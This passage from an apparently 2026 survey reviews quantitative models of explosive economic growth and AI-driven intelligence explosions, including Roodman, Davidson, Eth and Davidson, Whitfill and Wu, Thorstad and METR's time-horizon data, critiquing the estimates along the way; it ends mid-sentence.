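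Bottlenecks can also explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate. In the table, the ceiling is one divided by the share of tasks done by humans. If that share shrinks by 2% a year, the ceiling rises by about 2% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Capital's share of income need not rise either, because machines take on more tasks but each of those tasks becomes cheaper. An explosion would require the human share to reach zero on some date, or the elasticity to rise to 1 or more. Past growth rates and capital shares do not show whether either will happen.

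### Roodman's random hyperbola

David Roodman, writing for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, returned to the long historical record. He wanted a forecast based on how often growth had changed in the past, without special knowledge of the present. His series for gross world product begins in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

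Earlier authors had drawn a smooth hyperbola through such data and treated the deviations as errors. Roodman objects that a plague or a bad century changes everything afterwards, since a smaller economy also grows more slowly. He therefore put the randomness into the growth equation. In informal terms,

y'/y = sy^B + δ + ε

where y is world product, s a positive constant, δ any steady outside gain or loss, and ε a random shock at every moment. The growth exponent p is 1 + B.

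The substitution that solved the equation for cities also works here. Without shocks, u = y^(−B) obeys a linear equation, and y becomes infinite when u reaches zero. With shocks of a suitable form, u follows a random process that economists already used for interest rates, and its probabilities have exact formulas. These formulas let Roodman choose the constants that made the observed history most likely, even though his first two data points are 5,000 years apart and his last two are only nine years apart.

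His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If δ is ignored, the growth rate rises by 46% whenever output doubles. Kremer's comparable estimate for population up to 1960 was 1.22, so the hyperbola for output is gentler than the one for population.

Chance greatly affects when output explodes. In one of twenty simulated histories starting from 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC. In others it still had not by AD 5000. The median date was 1527. For simulations starting from the known output of 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but it did not. His ranges cover historical chance and uncertainty about the constants, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong, so a probability of 10⁻⁶⁹ has little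 meaning outside the model.

### How recent growth compares

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date, simulating many paths to the next data point, and checking where the actual value fell among them. If the model were right, the actual values would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the simulations. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four values since 1990 were low in the simulated range. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

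Growth is already far below the hyperbolic path. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7% a year. A hyperbola with B = 0.55 that ends in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and 9% in 2026. Roodman's own curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of 11% a year from 2019.

The date also depends on whether the curve has to match the current level of output or its growth rate. Roodman uses the 2019 level. If the curve keeps the same exponent but matches the growth rate of 3.7% instead, the critical time is about fifty years away, near 2069.

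Roodman's defence is theoretical. In standard growth models, the economy settles into steady growth because the modeller assumes that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. If output feeds back on every input, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either explodes or decays. This holds even when ideas get harder to find, within broad limits. In one of his simulations, all inputs except population start at 0.03117, and the economy explodes around 1800. If they start at 0.03107, 0.3% lower, it declines into permanent poverty. In another version, growth uses up natural resources, and the explosion turns into a collapse.

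He therefore interprets the infinity as a sign of instability, which could produce a boom, a crash or both. This is a reasonable warning, but it abandons most of the forecast. A model that allows output to soar or collapse at an unspecified time rules out only a long period of steady growth, and the richest countries have had one. American income per person, for example, has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820.

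### Can the early data support a hyperbola?

Ben Garfinkel raised a more basic objection in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He argued that the figures for ancient population are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate growth modes of the kind Hanson proposed.

Kremer's figures put the world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC, which implies growth of 0.0045% a year. If the first figure should be 2 million, growth was about four times faster, and if it should be 6 million, the population shrank. Nobody can confidently exclude either number. Roodman's early output figures depend on such estimates, so it is uncertain whether output grew or shrank during the longest interval in his main series.

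Roodman acknowledges that the early numbers are conjectural, and he starts in 10,000 BC partly because the figures for earlier dates are worse. But he argues that the estimates contain some information, since ancient China and Rome held censuses and historians have reasons for their guesses. Growth has accelerated so much since the ancient world that no plausible revision of the estimates would remove the acceleration. Roodman and Garfinkel both accept that growth accelerated, but they disagree about whether it did so gradually.

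Another reply is that growth theory, including Kremer's model, favours the hyperbola. That makes a gradual acceleration more plausible, though it relies on theory where evidence is missing. Defenders of explosive growth can also accept separate growth modes, since a history with two great jumps hardly rules out a third. But if each jump has its own cause, there is no special reason to trust the curve that leads to 2047.

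### Why growth stopped accelerating, and what AI might change

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, proposed that one theory could explain both ancient acceleration and modern steady growth. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he notes that the model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, but he does not take this at face value. When ideas get harder to find, keeping growth constant requires a growing number of researchers. Growth could accelerate as long as more output led to more people, but the demographic transition ended that feedback, and the same theory predicts the steady growth since about 1880.

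Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year and applies this explanation to AI. For most of the last 10,000 years, society could turn extra output into more labour, capital and technology. If AI systems could do people's work, society could do so again by building more machines.

On Davidson's account, growth should explode in 2047 only if machines can replace labour by then, and the long historical record does not show whether they will. The account explains the past better than Roodman's single equation because it covers the slowdown, but it was proposed after the slowdown had happened.

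The case for explosive growth under that condition is that factories can produce computers much faster than families can raise workers, and copies of a program need no schooling. Doubling machines, AI workers and technology together then more than doubles output, and the shift from human to machine labour adds a large one-off gain like the one in the bottleneck example.

The objections concern speed and completeness. Governments may restrict the technology, firms may take decades to reorganise around it, customers may insist on human service, and mines, power stations and factories take years to build. The equation for a Type I explosion gives an idea of how much the last objection matters. If society invests 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth of 30% requires capital to produce 1.75 times its own value every year, or its full value in seven months. In the starting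 example, capital took more than three years to produce its own value. If society invested half its output, capital could take seventeen months and growth would still reach 30%.

None of these objections proves that explosive growth is impossible, and several describe obstacles that might only delay it. But the argument for it depends on machines that can replace people in nearly every essential task, including building more machines. Economists disagree mostly about that premise, and about how quickly the change would happen if it were true.

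### What the series showed by 2026

American productivity has not accelerated since Nordhaus wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output per unit of combined labour and capital in private business outside farming rose by 0.8% in 2025, and that its growth slowed in each of the last two years.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds nine. For each indicator, the researchers simulate ordinary fluctuations around its 2010 level, based on data up to 2019. A value between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and a higher value counts as strong evidence. The ratings on 1 July 2026 were as follows.

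| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

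The researchers see no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the twelve indicators rated as mild or strong, whereas a fifth, or two to three, should do so by chance alone. But the comparison holds each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before will eventually rate as strong. Both of the strong indicators kept rising in this way. Growth of output and productivity, which a singularity is supposed to change, showed nothing unusual.

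Real interest rates are the newest addition to the mild group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated them neutral in an earlier edition. Rates serve as a test because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. In the simplest version of the theory, the real rate rises one for one with expected growth, and if people generally expected 30% growth, real rates would rise above 30%. A mild rise is far smaller than that, and government borrowing could also cause it.

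The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because it could not be sure which way the ratio should move. Under full automation Y = AK, so the ratio is 1/A. In the numerical example it falls from 3.3 to 1.2 in fifty years, while Nordhaus had expected it to rise. Part of the difference comes from units. A ratio that counts a computer of twice the quality as two computers can rise while the ratio based on cost falls. Unless the test specifies the unit and the stage of the process, neither a rise nor a fall would refute the theory.

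The supply-chain measures are a sharper test. They measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital, counting every supplier back to the raw materials. If machines could make more machines without human labour, that share would be 100%. In electronics, where this might be expected to start, the share was flat or slightly falling.

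## Models of AI that speeds up AI research, since 2010

An intelligence explosion would show up late in economic statistics, because AI systems could improve AI software for some time before the wider economy changed. Since 2010, philosophers, computer scientists and economists have therefore modelled the research process itself. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion, and these researchers have gradually turned his argument into a condition on measurable quantities.

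### Four early formulations

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises: people will build AI as intelligent as they are, this AI will lead to more intelligent AI, and that will lead to AI as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The last step relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, intelligence can approach a limit. If the first machine improves on people by 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving but never reach 22% above the human level. Chalmers gave reasons to find the thesis plausible but did not measure the proportion.

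In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter distinguished speed from intelligence. If a whole simulated society runs on ever faster computers, its members notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. Outside observers see an explosion until they can no longer follow it. Hutter also used a formal definition of intelligence as average success across all computable environments. Intelligence in this sense cannot become infinite, because it has a maximum, which an ideal agent called AIXI attains. But no computer can run AIXI, and Hutter did not estimate how far real machines are from the maximum or how fast they might approach it.

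In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average and grows if it causes more than one. He argued from the growth of the human brain that the returns had not diminished steeply during human evolution. This evidence is indirect, because natural selection rewards surviving offspring, not skill at designing brains. Yudkowsky had no figure for the returns in machines.

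The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the growth rate of a system's intelligence is optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose that the machine does all the work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence I, and that recalcitrance is proportional to I^s. Then dI/dt is proportional to I^(1−s). Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant (s = 0), and reaches infinity in finite time if recalcitrance falls as a power of intelligence (s < 0). Bostrom discussed why recalcitrance might be high or low but had no independent measure of it. Calculating it by dividing past effort by past progress makes the model fit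 any history.

### The research equation

Growth economics offers a way to estimate recalcitrance. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A doubles the useful work from the same computers, and let R be research effort. Then

A'/A = kR^λ A^(−β)

where k is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate one another's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as software improves. This is the equation from Charles Jones that Kremer used, with φ = 1 − β.

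Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and

A' = k'A^(1+λ−β)

where k' is another constant. This is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity when λ exceeds β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β exceeds 1.

The ratio r is useful because researchers can estimate it while people still do the research. Set λ = 1, let Q be the total research effort so far, and integrate the first equation:

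A^β = A₀^β + βkQ

Once cumulative effort Q is large, efficiency A grows as Q^(1/β), so each doubling of Q doubles A r times, where r = 1/β. When λ is below 1, r is λ/β instead, provided research effort grows at a steady rate.

In the automated loop, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table uses λ = 1 and a first doubling that lasts one month.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.4 |
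|---|---|---|
| β | 1.43 | 0.71 |
| Growth exponent p | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| Length of first five doublings, in days | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 |
| Time to a 32-fold gain | 300 days | 106 days |
| Time to a 1,024-fold gain | 4.5 years | 146 days |
| Time to infinity | never | 169 days |

The two cases are not sharply different at first. Even below the threshold, with r = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in ten months before progress becomes slow.

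The date depends on λ as well as the ratio r. Since p − 1 = λ(1 − 1/r), duplication of work, which lowers λ, slows the explosion even when r stays the same. If λ is ½ instead of 1, the example with r = 1.4 takes 322 days to reach infinity instead of 169.

### Estimates of r

The most detailed case that r may exceed 1 is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They ask whether software could improve at an accelerating rate on constant hardware once AI systems can do every task in AI research and development.

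They illustrate the threshold with one AI researcher who writes a paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, even though each doubling also doubles the number of researchers. If each doubling instead needs 50% more papers than the last, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5, and so on, with the total converging to 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

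Forethought estimates r using studies in which the research group Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and say preliminary work at Epoch suggested an equal or higher value for language models. But the estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th. If the first doubling takes one month and λ = 1, software at 0.8 takes about two years to improve a thousandfold, and its progress keeps slowing. At 2.4, it reaches infinity in three months.

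The estimates are also sensitive to how one counts research. Image-recognition software doubled in efficiency about every nine months. That gives r = 1.4 if cumulative research effort doubled every 12.6 months, but r = 0.89 if it doubled every eight. Counting researchers could miss a difference that large if their average ability changed or their tools improved. The image-recognition figures also measure the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI systems that can do research depends on the computing power needed to run one. Forethought acknowledges both problems.

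*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, models the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software in more detail. It draws heavily on the same estimates, so it is not independent evidence that r exceeds 1.

The starting speed is a rougher guess than r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, midway between eight months for training language models and about four for running them. They expect full automation to reduce the doubling time to a month or two, because the computers that train a leading system could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and eventually millions.

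Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the number of AI researchers grows but none is cleverer than the first, so the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. It lets each computer do more research, and it reduces the share of research tasks that only people can perform. If that share stayed fixed, it would create the same kind of bottleneck as in the economic models. Estimates of r from human research measure the first effect but provide little information about the second.

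### The compute bottleneck

AIs that do research need computers both to think of ideas and to test them. If the stock of computers is fixed, a million AI researchers may have to wait for the same machines to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this by letting research effort depend on both labour and research compute, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them. Their conditions for an explosion, in terms of r and β, are as follows:

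| Elasticity σ | Condition for an explosion | With r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 | Explosion |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research | Explosion only if γ is below 0.29 |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find | No explosion |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because that would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers. But the ceiling may be high. If labour and compute start with equal weight, unlimited labour doubles research effort when σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 16 when σ is 0.8. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent an explosion but still allow a large one-off acceleration.

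To estimate σ, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. A firm that keeps its costs down will use more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of the response reveals σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/c)

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and c the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute.

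They then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at nearly the size of the largest current models, instead of by the number of calculations. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

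A simplified example shows how the same data can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, firms use 100 times as much of it per employee, and the largest models become 100 times bigger. If compute is measured in calculations, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in use, so σ is 2. If it is measured in large experiments, each one now costs 10 times as much relative to wages, yet the number per employee has not changed, so σ is 0. The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

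The data are too poor to settle the question, with only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct series for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so it is unsurprising that the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

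The first estimate is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, unlike the original estimate.

The bottleneck also casts doubt on the estimates of r. Researchers had growing amounts of compute during the years Epoch studied. If some of the progress came from this extra compute, attributing all the progress to the researchers overestimates r for a world in which compute is fixed.

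Forethought replies that better algorithms make experiments more efficient, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. This holds if experiments stay the same size. If they must grow with the largest models, better algorithms help training and experiments equally, and the number of large experiments stays the same. AI researchers would then have to get better at extrapolating from small tests. Suppose σ is below 1 and the number of useful experiments rises as A^ε, where ε is an unmeasured exponent between 0 and 1. In the long run experiments are the scarcer input, so research effort also grows as A^ε, and the condition for an explosion becomes εr > 1. With r = 1.4, each doubling of software efficiency would have to increase the number of useful experiments by at least 64%.

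### The time each generation takes

In addition to experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour, compute for running AI systems, and compute for training them as possible bottlenecks. Training can slow progress because many improvements become available only after developers have trained a new system, which can take months.

Ord shows that this delay can prevent capability from becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose each AI system builds its successor in a separate step, whose length is the generation time. Capability can then reach infinity by a given date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and capability grows without limit over the whole series. If every generation takes at least a month, capability stays finite at every date, even if it increases a millionfold each time.

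A minimum generation time is plausible because some steps in building an AI system are hard to shorten indefinitely. Forethought suggests that efficiency gains could shorten training runs. This is true up to a point, but developers who use a gain to shorten training cannot also use it to train a larger system.

The process can still be fast with this minimum. In the example with r = 1.4, if each doubling needs a training run of at least two weeks, progress speeds up until the fifth doubling, when software is 32 times as efficient as at the start. After that, efficiency doubles every two weeks. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate for a time, become an exponential at machine speed, and finally level off.

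### Kendiukhov's model of 2020

Kendiukhov gave the loop a starting point. Let A be the level of AI and I the constant level of its human engineers. While people do the engineering,

dA/dt = kIA

which is exponential growth. Once A reaches I, AI takes over as the engineer, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA², with p = 2.

He measured A by processor performance, which he took to double every 18 months, a growth rate of 0.46 a year. He set human intelligence at 100 times the AI level of 2019, based on estimates of the brain's computing power. AI then takes ln 100/0.46, or about ten years, to reach the human level, and another 1/0.46, or 2.2 years, to reach infinity. That puts the singularity around 2030.

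Kendiukhov called this date a lower bound, because the gap between AI and people was probably larger than a hundredfold and hardware as powerful as a brain would not automatically be as intelligent. Each further factor of ten in the gap adds only five years. The form of the feedback matters more, because the singularity never comes if progress depends only on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence. The exponential stage can't show which form is correct, since any form fits it with a suitable value of k. He suggested looking for acceleration before AI fully matches its engineers.

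He also added random shocks in proportion to A²:

dA = kA²dt + σA²dW

where dW is a random change and σ now measures the size of the shocks. In his simulations, some runs exploded much later than the equation without shocks and others did not explode at all. He concluded that large enough shocks could cancel the singularity.

The exact result is stronger. Let u = 1/A, so that A becomes infinite when u reaches zero. The rules of stochastic calculus give

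du = (σ²/u − k)dt − σdW

The term σ²/u grows so large near zero that u never reaches it. Shocks of this kind, however small, therefore remove the singularity, and in the long run A fluctuates around an average of k/σ². The explosions in the simulations must come from calculating in discrete time steps. Roodman's shocks took a different form and left the singularity almost certain, so whether random shocks prevent an explosion depends on how they enter the model.

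### The framework of November 2025

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, tried to turn the growth equation into a test that companies and regulators could run. They replaced the equation with inequalities, so the test does not require knowing the exact form of the feedback. If capability I always grows at least as fast as aI^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than the critical time of the growth equation. If capability grows no faster than some function Φ(I) times a finite rate, and the integral of 1/Φ up to infinity diverges, it stays finite at every date. Both results follow from standard mathematics. They also claim a singularity when the inequality holds only above some level that capability has not yet reached. This does not follow, because capability might never reach that level. The time limit they give for this case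 is also negative.

The physical ceilings come from electrical power, cooling, memory and the speed of data connections. One ceiling follows from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At room temperature, 100 megawatts could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁸ bits a second. Turning this into a limit on AI progress also requires knowing the greatest gain in capability that each bit can produce. Jafari and colleagues treat this gain as a constant and do not estimate it, although better software finds more useful ways to process each bit.

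Ceilings on resources such as power provably prevent a singularity only when the integral of 1/Φ diverges. If Φ(I) = I², the integral converges, so a constant supply of power does not rule out a singularity. The ceilings stop growing resources from causing one, but they leave open whether the feedback from capability itself is strong enough to do so.

One of Jafari and colleagues' case studies contradicts this mathematics. In it, capital drives progress in AI and becomes infinite at a finite date. They state that capability stays finite if p is at most 1, but by their equations it must become infinite at the same date as capital.

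The proposed test estimates p directly from a record of capability, as the slope of the logarithm of the rate of improvement against the logarithm of capability within a moving time window. The test detects superlinear feedback when the slope exceeds 1 by more than the statistical error.

This is a reasonable idea, but the scale causes trouble. Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how far average error on a set of benchmarks has fallen, in logarithms, and set it to zero at a reference date. They claim that shifting or stretching the scale does not affect p, but shifting does. An exponentially growing quantity has p = 1, but if one subtracts its starting value, the test gives ½ when the quantity has doubled and 0.9 when it has grown tenfold. Capability on their scale also can never become infinite, because error cannot fall below the irreducible level that they specify for each benchmark.

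The test also needs a lot of data. By Jafari and colleagues' formula, if the random scatter in the logarithm of the improvement rate is as large as the spread in the logarithm of capability, detecting p = 1.29 with 80% reliability takes about 76 independent measurements, and detecting p = 1.1 takes about 620. With a short, noisy record, the test will usually fail to detect that p exceeds 1 even when it does. They nevertheless treat such a failure, together with a verified ceiling, as a certificate of safety.

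Jafari and colleagues fully prove the theorem about ceilings but only sketch proofs for several of the others. They propose a rolling test, safety thresholds and controls on power, but they do not apply the test to real data. They also omit the details of the controls and of how robust the results are to errors.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) questions the assumption that self-improving machines would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpassed people. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it.

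One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. His example is the density of computer chips, which according to Bloom and colleagues takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double as in the early 1970s. In the research equation, however, this shows only that β is above 0. Over about 43 years, density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. Chip research also needs factories and physical experiments, so that value does not apply to software. But the example shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

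Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to end any acceleration. The bottleneck objection is serious, and the evidence on σ does not resolve it. Physical limits are a weaker objection unless they are close, because distant limits barely delay hyperbolic growth.

He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. Ord replies that the usual chess rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning. Ord adds that a singularity would appear on both scales.

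That reply works only if growth continues to infinity. An explosion that stops once software is 1,024 times as efficient has gone through ten doublings, or about five years of progress at the present rate of one doubling every six months. It would compress those five years into a few months, but if each doubling adds the same amount to ability, it would not necessarily produce machines a thousand times as intelligent in any useful sense. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against claims about how far an explosion would go.

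His demand for strong evidence also applies more to the length of the explosion than to its start. An r of 1.4 is within the range that Epoch measured and is not extraordinary. But a long explosion requires r to stay above 1 as software improves far beyond anything in the data. With λ = 1, if β started at 0.71 and rose by only 0.05 with each doubling of software efficiency, r would fall below 1 after six doublings, a 64-fold gain.

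Even if Thorstad is right to doubt sustained acceleration, AI could still greatly increase the pace of research. Ord gives the example of a constant tenfold speed-up, which would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

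## Measuring whether AI research has passed the threshold

No laboratory has yet handed all of its AI research over to AI systems, so nobody can observe whether a fully automated research loop speeds up or stalls. Researchers can instead track how fast AI systems improve, how much of the research those systems do, and whether progress quickens as that share grows. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, the existing evidence was insufficient for forecasting, and an intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. Much better data came out over the rest of the year.

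### Time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (¼)^(1/β). This is a quarter of h if β = 1 but a sixteenth if β = ½, so forecasts for the two success rates are not interchangeable.

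In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Hyperbolic growth would produce shrinking doubling times like these. But METR had changed its set of tasks, and on the old set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

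The overall trend is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The separate *WeirdML Time Horizons* series also fits a single curve from June 2023 to February 2026, though it has no measured human times. Showing that growth is speeding up is much harder, because it requires comparing growth rates over short periods.

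### A growth exponent from three models

Three values from METR's January table allow a rough estimate of the growth exponent p. The calculation is illustrative and is not METR's own.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

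Between the first two releases the horizon grew at a rate of ln(60/3.5)/1.95, or about 1.46 a year. Over the next nine months the rate was about 2.24. In the growth equation, the growth rate is proportional to X^(p−1). Using the geometric midpoints of the two periods, 14.5 and 139 minutes, gives

p − 1 = ln(2.24/1.46)/ln(139/14.5) ≈ 0.19

So p is about 1.19, and the horizon becomes infinite in late 2027, which is 1/(0.19 × 2.24) ≈ 2.35 years after the middle of the second period. The next table repeats the calculation with one value changed at a time.

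| Change | Growth rates | p | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46, then 2.24 | 1.19 | Late 2027 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 106 minutes | 1.75, then 1.48 | 0.93 | Never |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 32 minutes | 1.13, then 3.08 | 1.44 | Spring 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 lower by 20% | 1.46, then 1.94 | 1.13 | 2029 |

Moving the middle value to the top of its interval turns the acceleration into a slowdown. This shift somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because METR tested the models on largely the same tasks, so the errors in their values should be partly correlated. But three models are clearly too few to show whether p is above 1.

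The last row reflects a later correction. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that METR's fitting method mistakenly included a penalty term until 3 March. Removing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but the longer trend hardly changed. Using METR's data as of April, Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023.

Later measurements could in principle distinguish the curve with p = 1.19 from a plain exponential that doubles every 89 days. Both give a horizon of about 15 hours for early April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that month, which fits both curves. By November, the first curve gives roughly 200 hours and the second roughly 90. However, 16 hours was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

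METR added much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which is no evidence for an asymptote.

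### The scale can decide the answer

On the time-horizon scale, every tenfold increase in task length counts as the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

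This strengthens the case for acceleration in the worked example, because most of the rise from 3.5 to 60 minutes falls in the easy range. If that range were completely flat, only the rise from 30 to 60 minutes would count. Progress in the first period would then be 0.36 a year instead of 1.46, and the later rate of 2.24 would be about six times as high.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a different scale, combining 37 benchmarks into one number (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Epoch thinks a faster trend began in early 2024 and estimates that the index has risen by about 15 points a year since then. This growth is linear (p = 0) on the index itself but exponential (p = 1) if capability is measured by the exponential of the index.

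The problem remains even when progress speeds up. Suppose an index rises from 140 to 165 while its yearly gain goes from 15 to 28.5 points. The table gives estimates of p from these same two observations on three scales.

| Scale | p | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| The index itself | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| The index minus 100 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| The exponential of the index | 1.03 | 1.4 |

The index's zero point has no physical meaning, and neither does the choice between a score and its exponential, so the rolling test that Jafari and colleagues proposed would have the same problem here.

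Other measurements avoid this problem. Estimates of r use the computing power needed to reach a fixed result because it has a natural unit. A laboratory could also time how long similar teams take to reach the same result with and without AI. A third possibility is to measure the strength of the whole feedback loop.

### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by METR's Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, takes this last approach. Its September 2026 version asks how much a small improvement in algorithms eventually adds to further improvement, with people and computers held fixed. Acceleration sustains itself if

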